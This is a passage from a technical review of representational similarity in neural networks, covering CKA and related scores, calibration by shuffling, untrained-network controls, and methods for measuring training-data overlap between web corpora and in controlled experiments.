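| CKA | Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling | Rises with the length of the vectors |
| RSA by rank | Any that keep all pairs in the same order of distance | About 0 |
| Procrustes | Rotation and reflection | Rises with the length of the vectors |
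| Stitching | Any that the translating layer can undo, or that B's upper layers don't use | A large penalty, unless the translating layer is powerful enough to do the task itself |

Some similarity scores are unaffected by any invertible linear map, including stretching. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score gives the same value for all representations whose vectors are at least as long as the number of test items, whatever the networks learned. This is usually the case for large language models, because their vectors have thousands of numbers and researchers often compare them on about a thousand items. Such a score might otherwise seem the best choice, since next-token prediction fixes a representation only up to an invertible linear map.

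### Why unrelated networks can have a high CKA

Suppose a model places four items at equal distances from one another. After centring and scaling, its table of dot products has 3/4 in each diagonal position, where an item is compared with itself, and −1/4 everywhere else. Any other model that spaces the four items equally has the same table, so the CKA of the two models is exactly 1. But neither model places any pair of items closer together than any other pair, so the perfect score does not reflect any interesting shared structure.

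Long random vectors come close to this situation. The more numbers they contain, the more nearly equal their lengths and the distances between them become. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the CKA of unrelated random data. If both models have vectors of length *d*, also called the width, the formula simplifies to

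CKA by chance ≈ *d* / (*d* + *n* + 1).

| Width of both models | CKA by chance with 1,024 items |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 |

The wider models appear much more similar, even though all the numbers are random. Real representations vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers the similarity expected by chance, so the formula can't correct scores from real networks.

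Murphy and colleagues show how this can mislead in practice. They compared two image networks with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same photographs, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the photographs. For magnetic recordings (MEG), plain CKA was the same before and after shuffling, so the apparent match did not depend on which photograph a person was looking at. For brain scans (fMRI), plain CKA was only slightly higher with the correct order. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal, gave zero for the shuffled data and a small positive score for the correctly ordered fMRI scans.

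RSA largely avoids this problem. When all distances are nearly equal, the small remaining differences rank the pairs randomly, and two random rankings don't correlate.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the shuffling test into a correction that works for any of these scores. They compute the score for the correctly paired items, then shuffle the order of B's items and compute it again, repeating this 200 to 500 times. Shuffling leaves each model's own geometry intact and breaks only the link between A's items and B's. They then find the threshold *t* that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time. For a score with a maximum of 1,

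calibrated score = (raw score − *t*) / (1 − *t*), or 0 if the raw score is below *t*.

Suppose two models have a raw CKA of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50. Their calibrated CKA is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20. If their raw neighbour score is 0.20 and its threshold is 0.012, calibration lowers it only slightly, to 0.19.

The correction matters most when models differ in size. In one test, Gröger and colleagues used the same 1,024 pictures to compare pairs of image networks from one family that differed only in width. The threshold was higher for pairs of wider networks, with a correlation of 0.88 between width and threshold.

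A second distortion comes from depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144, so deeper networks look more similar. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all of one network's layers and search for the highest score again. They repeat this with different shuffles and use the resulting maxima to set the threshold. Correcting each pair of layers separately would not account for the researcher picking the highest score afterwards.

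Both distortions grow with model size, so in raw scores they look just like convergence.

### What remains of the trend

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original hypothesis paper's comparison of image and language models. They used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared 12 language models with 17 image models, for 204 pairs in total. For each pair, they took the highest similarity score over all layers. They also ranked the language models by capability and calculated how strongly this ranking correlated with the similarity score across the pairs.

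| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The 0.86 and 0.45 measure how consistently CKA with the image models rises with a language model's capability. They are not CKA scores, and they don't measure how steeply similarity rises. Before calibration, a more capable language model nearly always had a higher CKA with the image models, and after calibration this pattern was much less regular. The fall to 0.45 does not mean that the models' similarity halved.

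Gröger and colleagues conclude that the convergence in CKA largely disappears. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but each language model appears in 17 of the 204 pairs, so there are far fewer than 204 independent observations. Debiased CKA shows no trend. Calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely on artificial data, so it is odd that they differ here, and the exact size of the remaining trend is uncertain. The result for shared neighbours is much clearer.

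Calibration removed most of the trend in CKA, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and shared neighbours. Image and language models are therefore similar as measured by CKA, but CKA gives little evidence that they are converging.

On this basis, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, named after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It holds that networks are converging to "shared local neighborhood relationships". This is a weaker claim than the platonic hypothesis, because models with the same neighbours can still differ in the rest of their geometry. The researchers also tried a form of CKA that counts only very close items and depends on the exact distances between them. Its raw scores were near 1 but fell to about zero after calibration. The models matched on which items were neighbours but not on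 how far apart they were.

This is less than the mutual-information argument of Huh and colleagues predicts. Their ideal learners would have the same dot products up to a constant, and so the same distances as well as the same neighbours. Real networks don't meet the argument's conditions, so the finding doesn't refute the shared-world explanation, but it limits how much agreement there is to explain. It also doesn't favour any of the four explanations, since the score would stay high after calibration whichever was right.

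### Neighbours, distances and scale

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the neighbour score and CKA differ in two ways. The neighbour score is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA covers the whole set and depends on numerical values. If one shows convergence and the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason.

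To separate them, You et al. needed a score that covers the whole set but doesn't depend on distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all *n* items through *n* − 1 links with the smallest possible total length. If the items form two distant clumps, each item's nearest neighbours may all be in its own clump, but the tree must include a link between the two. The global score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

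They then made distance-sensitive versions of both scores. A shared neighbour or link counts fully only if its relative length is the same in both models. Otherwise its weight is

exp(−|ln *a* − ln *b*| / *τ*),

where *a* and *b* are its lengths in the two models, after scaling each model's distances to a common standard. A smaller *τ* makes the test stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link's weight is 0.91 for *τ* = 1, 0.39 for *τ* = 0.1 and almost zero for *τ* = 0.01.

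You and colleagues used the same 1,024 captioned pictures and the same number of model pairs as Gröger and colleagues, and calibrated every score. Without the distance requirement, both the local and the global score generally rose with model size. With it, both fell at nearly the same rate:

| Strictness (*τ*) | Share of the neighbour score that remains | Share of the tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
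| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores were bound to fall somewhat, because a stricter test gives less credit for the same mismatch. The researchers therefore checked whether larger language models still ranked higher within their own families. For the neighbour score, the average rank correlation with model size was 0.91 without distances, 0.74 at *τ* = 1 and 0.29 at the strictest setting. For the tree score, the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and then to 0.13. If stricter tests had shrunk all the scores by the same factor, these correlations would have stayed the same. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

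The local half of this agrees with Gröger and colleagues, but the global half is doubtful because the evidence for convergence beyond close neighbours is so far weak. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that about 88% of the links shared by the image and language models' trees are of this kind, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score with *k* = 1. This would also explain why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between their local and global scores. The trees share more of the other links than chance would produce, but no trend with model size has been established for them.

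### Untrained networks as a control

Shuffling tests whether two models respond to the same items in related ways, but not whether they learned to do so. Two photographs of a white wall have nearly identical pixels, so almost any network, trained or not, will give them similar vectors. Two untrained networks can therefore agree far more on correctly paired photographs than on shuffled ones. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero when they passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks, but those inputs were random numbers, which don't fall into clear groups as photographs and sentences do.

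Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrate the problem with 20 small photographs. They made two "random" networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained image network, and found a CKA of 0.99 between their first layers. A trained network and a version of it trained further on similar photographs scored only 0.95, although they should have had more in common.

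Their remedy is to calculate a third table, *K*⁰, from the similarities between the raw inputs, and to subtract as much of it as possible from each network's table:

corrected *K* = *K* − *αK*⁰,

with *α* chosen by regression to give the best fit. CKA on the corrected tables was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which is the expected order. In a larger test, the correction helped to distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs involving random ones in the earlier layers, but both versions of CKA failed almost completely in the later ones. The correction subtracts only similarity that is already visible in the raw inputs. It doesn't remove other effects of a shared design.

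Comparing trained networks with untrained ones of the same design is a more direct control, because untrained networks have learned nothing from data. *Convergence Without Understanding* applies this control to 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness.

The untrained models had higher CKA than the trained ones (0.864 against 0.612) and more shared neighbours (0.592 against 0.435). The paper infers that training makes models less similar, and that any remaining similarity comes from architecture and data statistics.

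The CKA figures are weak support for this. The study used plain CKA with only 800 items. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, a typical width for models with seven billion parameters, the chance formula gives 0.84 for unrelated random data. The true chance level was probably lower, because some of the models are narrower and real vectors are less evenly spread, but much of the 0.864 may not reflect how the networks represent the problems. Averaging over different layers could also have reversed the ranking. The paper reports a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, but 0.274 for the layers after the point where a model's answer becomes predictable.

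The neighbour scores are harder to dismiss, since chance would produce only about 0.01. Untrained language models evidently do represent the same pairs of problems as similar. This is probably because an untrained transformer mixes the vectors of the words in a text roughly evenly, so texts with many words in common get similar vectors. The four sets of problems also differ in style and length, which alone would give any two networks some neighbours in common. The study cites Cui and colleagues on this effect but reports no correction for it.

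Even if the scores are sound, the similarity between trained networks may not be left over from before training. Two untrained networks might both place "The bank raised its rates" near "The bank of the river flooded" because the sentences share words. After training, both might instead place the first sentence near "Borrowing became more expensive". The trained networks could then have a somewhat lower similarity score than the untrained ones, even though all of their similarity was learned. Subtracting one score from the other can't separate inherited similarity from learned similarity, because a score measures how similar two networks are, not which sentences they both place close together.

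A better test would compare each trained model with an untrained copy of itself. If the trained models' agreement were left over from their architecture, each should still resemble its untrained copy. Kornblith and colleagues found low similarity between trained and untrained image networks, which suggests that little was left over in those networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares trained models only with each other, and does the same for untrained models.

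The study shows that a high raw similarity score between language models isn't evidence of learning. But it didn't vary the training data, so it can't separate the effect of the data's statistics on similarity from the effect of the world the data describes.

### A checklist for similarity results

Untrained networks provide a floor for a similarity score. Networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, or seeds, provide a practical ceiling. If networks trained on separate data score 0.50, changing the data made little difference when the ceiling is 0.55, but a large difference when it is 0.95. Scores also vary from seed to seed, so the comparison needs more than one pair of networks.

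Kornblith and colleagues used such pairs to test the similarity scores. For each layer of one network, a good score should be highest for the same layer of the other. CKA passed this test, while several older scores failed.

No single score is enough, because each leaves something out. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites a collection of models in which CKA, RSA and a score based on linear regression have correlations of only 0.64 to 0.73 with one another. It also shows that features irrelevant to the task can dominate RSA and make two networks that compute the same function appear different. A newer score, used in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), compares the direction from one item to another. The paper finds that further training can reduce this kind of similarity while item-by-item similarity persists.

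Before using a similarity result to judge between explanations, a reader can check four things:

1. Shuffled pairing: the score should exceed what the same two models get with shuffled items, including any search for the best layers.
2. Untrained models: networks of the same design without training should score clearly lower on the same items. If they don't, the score alone can't show that the similarity was learned.
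3. Same recipe, different seeds: the drop from this ceiling shows how much a change of data or design matters.
4. More than one score: if only shared neighbours increase with model size, the finding is about neighbours, not about the whole representation.

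## Finding out how much training data two models share

To judge whether shared documents explain the similarity between two models, we have to compare their training data. We can't infer from a similarity score, even a sound one, whether the models learned from the same pages. Knowing that both developers used Common Crawl is not enough either, because they may have used different crawls and kept different pages from them.

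C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019, while FineWeb, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, draws on 96 crawls. Separate crawls still have a lot in common. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) estimates that about 40% of the web domains within Common Crawl's reach form a stable core that appears in crawl after crawl, while the rest appear only intermittently. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing near-copies across all 96 crawls eliminated up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones.

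Filtering makes training sets less alike. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applied two quality filters to the same 2021 crawl, one favouring educational text and the other informative text. Only 368 domains appeared in the top 1,000 for both filters.

### Four levels of overlap

| Level | Example | Explanations it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Identical documents | The same article about dogs, character for character | Shared documents |
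| Near-copies | One news agency report on two newspapers' sites | Shared documents |
| Same site or subject | Two different articles about dogs from one encyclopaedia | Shared description, shared world |
| Same overall distribution | Two corpora with a similar mix of subjects, vocabulary and formats | Shared description, shared world |

If two models' training sets share many identical documents or near-copies, the shared-documents explanation could be right, but the models might have been just as similar without them. Finding few such documents counts against that explanation, provided the search could have detected them. Similar subjects and vocabulary in the two training sets can't distinguish the shared-description explanation from the shared-world one.

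Overlap also depends on which corpus comes first:

overlap of A with B = documents in A that also occur in B / all documents in A.

FineWeb-Edu is a selection of 1.3 trillion tokens from FineWeb's 15 trillion, so it is entirely contained in FineWeb but makes up only about 9% of it.

### Addresses, hashes and near-copies

The quickest method is to match web addresses, but it misses copies of a page at other addresses and wrongly counts pages whose text changed between two crawls. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) compared separately crawled pages from German academic websites with the German part of FineWeb2, FineWeb's multilingual successor. Addresses matched for 6.2% of the academic pages, while a search for near-copies flagged 11.3%. For PDF files, compared with the FinePDFs collection, addresses matched more often than texts (16.9% against 15.6%), possibly because the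 files had changed or the two teams had extracted their text differently.

Matching addresses can still give a rough estimate of how much text two corpora share. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues crawled seven South Slavic national webs twice, two to three years apart (*The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, 2026). Across the seven pairs of corpora, the share of common addresses had a correlation of 0.91 with the share of common texts. On average, 82% of the texts in the second crawl were new, so two crawls of the same national web don't necessarily contain the same documents.

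A second method compares hashes, short codes computed from a document's full text. Identical texts always get the same code, so this works well even for billions of documents. But one extra space or a missing menu line changes the code, so the method treats two versions of a page as unrelated.

MinHash finds near-copies by estimating how many short word sequences two documents share. In Penedo and colleagues' version, a program does the following:

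1. It lists every run of five consecutive words in a document.
2. It applies 112 hash functions to the runs and keeps the smallest value from each, which gives 112 numbers per document.
3. It divides these into 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as near-copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group.

This works because, for each hash function, the probability that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity,

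*J* = runs in both documents / runs in either document.

The probability of flagging a pair is therefore 1 − (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁴. This is 5% for *J* = 0.5, 77% for *J* = 0.75 and over 99.9% for *J* = 0.9.

If a 400-word page has 396 different runs, replacing one word in the middle changes five of them, so *J* is 391/401, or 0.98, and MinHash will almost certainly find the copy. Replacing every tenth word lowers *J* to about 0.34, and MinHash will almost certainly miss the copy, although both pages have nearly the same meaning. It also misses translations and short articles pasted into much longer pages, and some pairs it flags are not close copies. Idahl and colleagues therefore call their matches candidates and warn that the totals are not a strict upper limit on near-copies.

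### How much public corpora overlap

In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) compared ten corpora by hashing the full text of every document. Two of them were C4 and mC4-en, the English part of C4's multilingual successor. The Common Crawl data behind mC4-en includes everything Google used for C4, and mC4-en has about eleven times as many documents. If mC4-en contained all of C4, C4's documents would make up about 9% of it, but they made up only 0.04%.

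Elazar and colleagues speculate that C4 and mC4-en format their text differently, and their other results support this. C4, mC4-en and OSCAR, another corpus drawn from Common Crawl, have 6,767,877 web addresses in common but only 12,854 identical texts. Some of those pages will have changed between crawls, but that can't explain why the scientific corpus peS2o has no documents identical to those in S2ORC, even though it is a cleaned version of S2ORC. The 0.04% is therefore a minimum for the pages that C4 and mC4-en share, so it isn't evidence that models trained on them saw different pages.

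Searches for near-copies give very different results. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) applied MinHash to public web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. The table shows how many billions of tokens four of the main corpora share. HPLT also includes pages from the Internet Archive, and the C4 here is the multilingual version.

| Pair of corpora | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
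|---|---|---|---|
| C4 and CulturaX | 9.16 | 5.23 | 1.49 |
| CulturaX and FineWeb-2 | 6.11 | 5.18 | 0.54 |
| FineWeb-2 and HPLT | 5.62 | 9.19 | 2.08 |
| CulturaX and HPLT | 2.76 | 1.62 | 0.49 |
| C4 and FineWeb-2 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| C4 and HPLT | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

These figures understate the overlap. Added to the figures for pairs that involve other corpora, they equal the study's total for text found in exactly two corpora, so they apparently omit text shared by three or more, which in Arabic is another 25 billion tokens. A better measure is the share of each corpus's documents that have a near-copy in any other corpus. In Arabic, by the study's document counts, this is roughly 56% for FineWeb-2, 53% for C4 and 37% for HPLT.

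CulturaX combines data from mC4 and OSCAR, so its overlap with C4 is partly deliberate. FineWeb-2 and HPLT are separate projects, so their large overlap is better evidence that independent teams end up with the same pages. None of these counts cover English, the main language of most models in similarity studies.

Counting each document once can also understate how much training data two models share. Penedo and colleagues were left with 20 trillion tokens when they removed near-copies within each crawl, but only 4 trillion when they removed them across all crawls. Models trained on the smaller set performed worse, so they kept the larger one. A page that appears in 50 crawls can therefore appear 50 times in FineWeb, and a model may spend much of its training on the same recurring pages.

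### Telling apart corpora from the same archive

Even if two corpora share many pages, their overall distributions can differ. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested whether a program can identify which corpus a text came from. They used seven English datasets, all filtered from Common Crawl. For each comparison, they trained a small language model on 160 million tokens per dataset and tested it on 8,192 new texts from each.

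| Datasets to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| C4 and DolmaCC | 69% | 50% |
| FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | 78% | 50% |
| C4 and FineWeb | 87% | 50% |
| FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline | 99% | 50% |
| C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb | 75% | 33% |
| The same three, DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2 | 61% | 20% |

Two machine learning researchers who tried to separate C4 from FineWeb by reading got only 63% right.

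Much of the difference between the datasets is in formatting. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar features, the classifier's accuracy at telling C4 from FineWeb fell from 87% to 72%. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies reached 63%, so the vocabulary differs too. DCLM-Baseline is especially easy to recognise because the tool that extracted its text often put blank lines between sentences.

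A classifier can distinguish two corpora with high accuracy even when they share many documents. FineWeb-Edu lies entirely within FineWeb, yet the classifier usually distinguished them because educational pages are far more common in FineWeb-Edu. A classifier could also separate two versions of the same page if their formatting differed. The test measures differences in distribution, so it can't replace a search for copies.

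The differences persist in models trained on the datasets. Mansour and Heckel generated text from three such models, trained on RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, giving each only a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89% of the generated texts to the right dataset, about the same as for the original texts. So models can learn different distributions even when their data came from one archive, which weakens any explanation of their similarity based on the archive alone. However, the study did not compare the models' representations, and formatting may have little effect on whether a model places "dog" near "wolf".

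### Overlap outside the web crawl

Most training sets also include material from outside Common Crawl, and many developers choose the same sources. Penedo and colleagues list Wikipedia, books and research papers among the common additions. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in both The Pile and RedPajama was the same 28-million-token social science encyclopaedia, from a collection of books called Books3. These two corpora also have 592,364 documents in common with The Stack, a corpus of computer code. The Pythia models were trained on The Pile, and RedPajama imitates the training data of the first LLaMA models. Pythia and LLaMA therefore share books and code as well as web pages.

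Image models can share sources with language models too. LAION's image collection takes its captions from web pages, and the text of those pages may be in a language model's training set. Elazar and colleagues found 30,602 texts that occur in all three of LAION, C4 and RedPajama, but full-text matching is poorly suited to this comparison. Half of LAION's captions have ten tokens or fewer, while the median C4 document has 227. Even if C4 contained the page around every caption, the caption and the page would have different hashes. Finding this overlap would require matching the URLs of the pages where the images appeared.

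Models can also come to share a source of data by training on another model's output. Mansour and Heckel gave seven chat models the same prompts from OpenHermes, a public training set, and trained a classifier to tell their answers apart. The classifier could distinguish most pairs, but for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 it was wrong 48.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A much stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time. The two models were easier to distinguish on prompts from two other collections. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek-V3 may have trained on GPT-4o's answers to the OpenHermes prompts.

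To test whether such training has this effect, they trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on 30,000 GPT-4o answers. The stronger classifier's accuracy in telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97% to 80%. This makes the suggestion plausible, but it is still inferred from similar writing, not from records of what DeepSeek used.

Developers may also pick up model-written text unintentionally. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues inspected the largest sites in some of their crawls and removed those whose text was mostly machine-generated, machine-translated or garbled. These sites supplied 1% of all texts in 2021 and 2022, but 15% in 2024. If two models were trained on different answers from the same chatbot, a search for copied documents would find no overlap, even though a single source wrote all the answers. This connection is closest to the shared-description explanation.

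Models may also appear more similar because they saw the test items in training. Both Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues compared image and language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Language models have very probably seen many of these captions in training, and image models may have seen the pictures. If both learned unusually detailed representations of familiar items, they might be more similar on these items than on new ones. Calibration by shuffling would not reveal this, because shuffling also breaks the pairing between a familiar picture and its familiar caption. A better check would be to repeat the comparison with pictures and captions made after both models finished training.

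Standard test questions have the same problem. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for the questions in 82 benchmarks. RedPajama contained every test question from COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, while C4 contained 0.6% of them. If COPA were used to measure the similarity between a model trained on RedPajama and one trained on C4, the questions would thus be in the first model's training data but mostly new to the second.

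### What developers disclose

All these methods require access to the training data. Anyone with enough computing power can apply them to models trained on public corpora such as C4, The Pile or FineWeb. Knowing how often the developer repeated each source also helps.

For many leading models, it is impossible to find out how much training data they share, because their developers disclose too little about it. Elazar and colleagues noted in 2023 that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had revealed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the datasets behind Llama 3 and Mixtral were not public either, although the models can be downloaded. They also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own web crawlers. A private crawler can visit the same pages as Common Crawl, so using one doesn't show that a company's training documents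 differ from those in Common Crawl.

Without the data, outsiders can't calculate what share of documents two such models have in common, or check whether either has seen the test items. They can sometimes estimate the broad mixture of sources. Mansour and Heckel took two models with known training mixtures, generated 2,048 texts from each by starting with random tokens, and classified the texts by source. The estimated shares of books, code and Wikipedia were close to the true ones, but the classifier confused C4 with other Common Crawl text. The method also needs a model that has had only pretraining, because a chat model responds to a random token with a greeting. Even an accurate estimate would give only the proportion of each source, not which pages a model saw. To know the overlap exactly, researchers have to train their own models on data they have divided themselves.

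## Varying the overlap in controlled experiments

Researchers can divide training data so that two networks share any fraction of it, from none to all. In *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2026) did this with both pictures and text. They trained pairs of networks of the same design, varied how much training data the two shared, and compared their representations.

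### One dataset divided between two networks

The experiments trained three types of small network. ResNet-18, an image classifier, learned the categories in CIFAR-100 or in TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. An autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them, learned from CIFAR-10. A small transformer, nanoGPT, learned to predict the next token in Shakespeare or in TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories.

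The researchers divided a text by cutting it into 80 equal blocks and assigning each block at random. They divided a picture collection by giving both networks the same categories but different photographs. They varied the shared fraction from 0 to 1 and kept the size of each training set the same. They trained ten pairs of networks on pictures and six pairs on text, using different seeds.

| Network and training data | CKA at zero overlap | CKA at full overlap | Rise |
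|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| nanoGPT, Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Autoencoder, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

These figures come from the study's 2025 version. They are the end points of straight lines that the researchers fitted to scores on test items of the same kind as the training data. The line accounts for 98% of the variation in the scores for the two ResNet rows and 53% for nanoGPT. When the researchers tested the ResNets on unfamiliar pictures of handwritten digits and house numbers, CKA still rose with overlap, by 0.04 to 0.10, but the scores scattered widely around the line.

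The autoencoder is the main exception. Li, Vu and colleagues suggest that it was too small to learn rich representations. Its similarity score of 0.99 also left almost no room for an increase. A network trained to reconstruct pixels probably represents images with similar pixels in similar ways, whichever images it trained on. The networks trained on TinyStories showed much the same pattern, with a CKA of about 0.97 at every level of overlap. A larger language model generated those stories, so any two halves of the collection come from the same source.

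The latest version of the study adds larger language models and image-generating diffusion models, and it states its conclusion more cautiously. In 2025 the researchers wrote that overlap drives similarity. They now call the two "positively associated" in many of their settings, with clear evidence in classification and weaker trends in text generation. Because the researchers set the overlap themselves, the rises in the table are effects of it. The weaker trend in text generation matters more here, since most of the language models whose similarity is in dispute generate text.

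### Reading the score at zero overlap

Two CIFAR-100 networks with no training photographs in common still had a CKA of 0.45, about four-fifths of the score at full overlap. This doesn't show that the world accounts for the remaining similarity, because both halves came from one collection, in which the same people chose the categories and shrank every photograph to the same size. Similarly, both halves of the Shakespeare text have the same author. The experiment removes shared documents but not shared description, shared design or the shared world.

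The following invented numbers show what a researcher would need in order to go further.

| Pair of networks (invented numbers) | CKA |
|---|---|
| Same source, all documents shared | 0.60 |
| Same source, no documents shared | 0.50 |
| Different sources, no documents shared | 0.30 |
| Same design, untrained | 0.10 |

Training on the same documents adds 0.10 to the similarity score. Drawing the documents from one source instead of two adds another 0.20, which could come from either the subjects the source covers or the way it describes them. Networks trained on different sources still score 0.30, which might come from the world, from habits common to both sources, or from the design of the networks. The untrained pair's low score makes design alone an unlikely explanation, although that score can't simply be subtracted from the others.

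A study that measures only the first two rows shows that sharing documents raises similarity by 0.10, from 0.50 to 0.60. It doesn't show that shared documents explain most of the similarity, since 0.50 was there without them. It also doesn't show whether that 0.50 would remain if the source of the data changed.

Li, Vu and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the third row. They trained each nanoGPT on up to three whole collections of material such as stories, computer code, textbooks and Wikipedia, and varied how many collections the two networks shared. On text from collections that neither network had seen, the fitted CKA rose from 0.58 when the networks shared no collections to 1.00 when they shared all of them. This rise of 0.42 is six times the rise for Shakespeare. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different texts, and because networks that share a collection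 also share its documents. Still, it suggests that for these small models, the choice of source affects similarity much more than the choice of documents within it.

The equivalent experiment with pictures varied how many categories two ResNets shared. On CIFAR-100 the trend reversed, with CKA falling from about 0.745 when the networks shared a fifth of their categories to 0.665 when they shared four-fifths. The researchers attribute this to a wider spread of features in networks that handle more varied categories. However, the test pictures came only from the shared categories, so the test set changed with the overlap, which alone could have changed the score.

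CKA can also miss fine differences between classifiers. When ResNets learned the ten categories of CIFAR-10 from divided data, their CKA was between about 0.92 and 0.94, but their mutual nearest-neighbour score was only about 0.06 to 0.10. Presumably both networks sorted the images into the same ten groups but differed in which images they placed closest together within each group. *Dogs aren't Cars* describes this effect in vision models generally. When the test images span many categories, CKA mostly measures whether both models can do the task, and restricting the images to dog breeds reveals the differences between the models. The paper also finds the highest CKA among the models with the least capacity, which is the opposite of what we would expect if representations converged as models became more capable.

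### The same pictures with different labels

In all these experiments, increasing the shared data also gave the networks more of the same material to learn from, and in some it gave them more of the same categories. To vary the task alone, Li, Vu and colleagues built ColorShapeDigit800K, a dataset of pictures labelled by colour, shape and digit. They trained every network on the same pictures and changed only the labels it had to predict.

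| Labels for the two networks | CKA |
|---|---|
| Shape for one, digit for the other | 0.01 |
| Two labels each, one of them in common | 0.33 |
| All three labels for both | 0.65 |

The scores again come from a fitted line. All the networks were at least 98% accurate, so poor training doesn't explain the low scores. Two networks trained on identical pictures learned representations with almost nothing in common when one had to name the shape and the other the digit.

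Shared inputs are therefore not enough to make classifiers similar. This fits Ziyin and Chuang's prediction that changing the labels breaks the match between two networks, although they proved it only for linear networks. The result applies less directly to language models, because the labels in next-token prediction are part of the text. Two language models that train on the same pages also learn nearly the same task, so sharing documents might make them similar.

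In this dataset, the number of labels each network had to learn increased with the overlap, from one to three. Park found that networks trained on several geometric tasks grew more similar even when they had no task in common, so the additional labels may explain some of the rise from 0.01 to 0.65. A cleaner design would give every network the same number of labels and vary only how many they share.

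Li, Vu and colleagues summarise their results in three figures for the mutual information between overlap and CKA:

| What varied | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Data overlap | 0.360 |
| Task overlap, same pictures | 0.566 |
| Both together | 0.747 |

Mutual information measures how well one quantity predicts another, whatever the size of the change, so this result doesn't show that tasks matter more than data. Suppose zero overlap always gives a CKA of 0.50 and full overlap always gives 0.51, with equally many pairs of each kind. The overlap can then be inferred exactly from the score, and the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69. If zero overlap instead gives scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, and full overlap gives scores spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, the average rise is twenty times larger. But half the scores fall between 0.4 and 0.6, where either overlap is possible, so the mutual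 information is only 0.35.

The three figures also come from different sets of networks and datasets. The figure for tasks is based on one type of network and one dataset of artificial pictures. The figure for data is an average over three types of network, including the autoencoder whose scores hardly changed. The highest possible value also differs, because it depends on the number of overlap levels in the experiment. It is ln 3, or 1.10, for three equally common levels and higher for more. The slopes in the first table are a better guide to the size of the effect, though only within each dataset.

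### How much the random seed changes

At full overlap, two CIFAR-100 networks with the same design, objective and photographs had a CKA of only 0.57. Different random seeds were enough to cause this dissimilarity. In language models, the variation between seeds changes with model size and stage of training.

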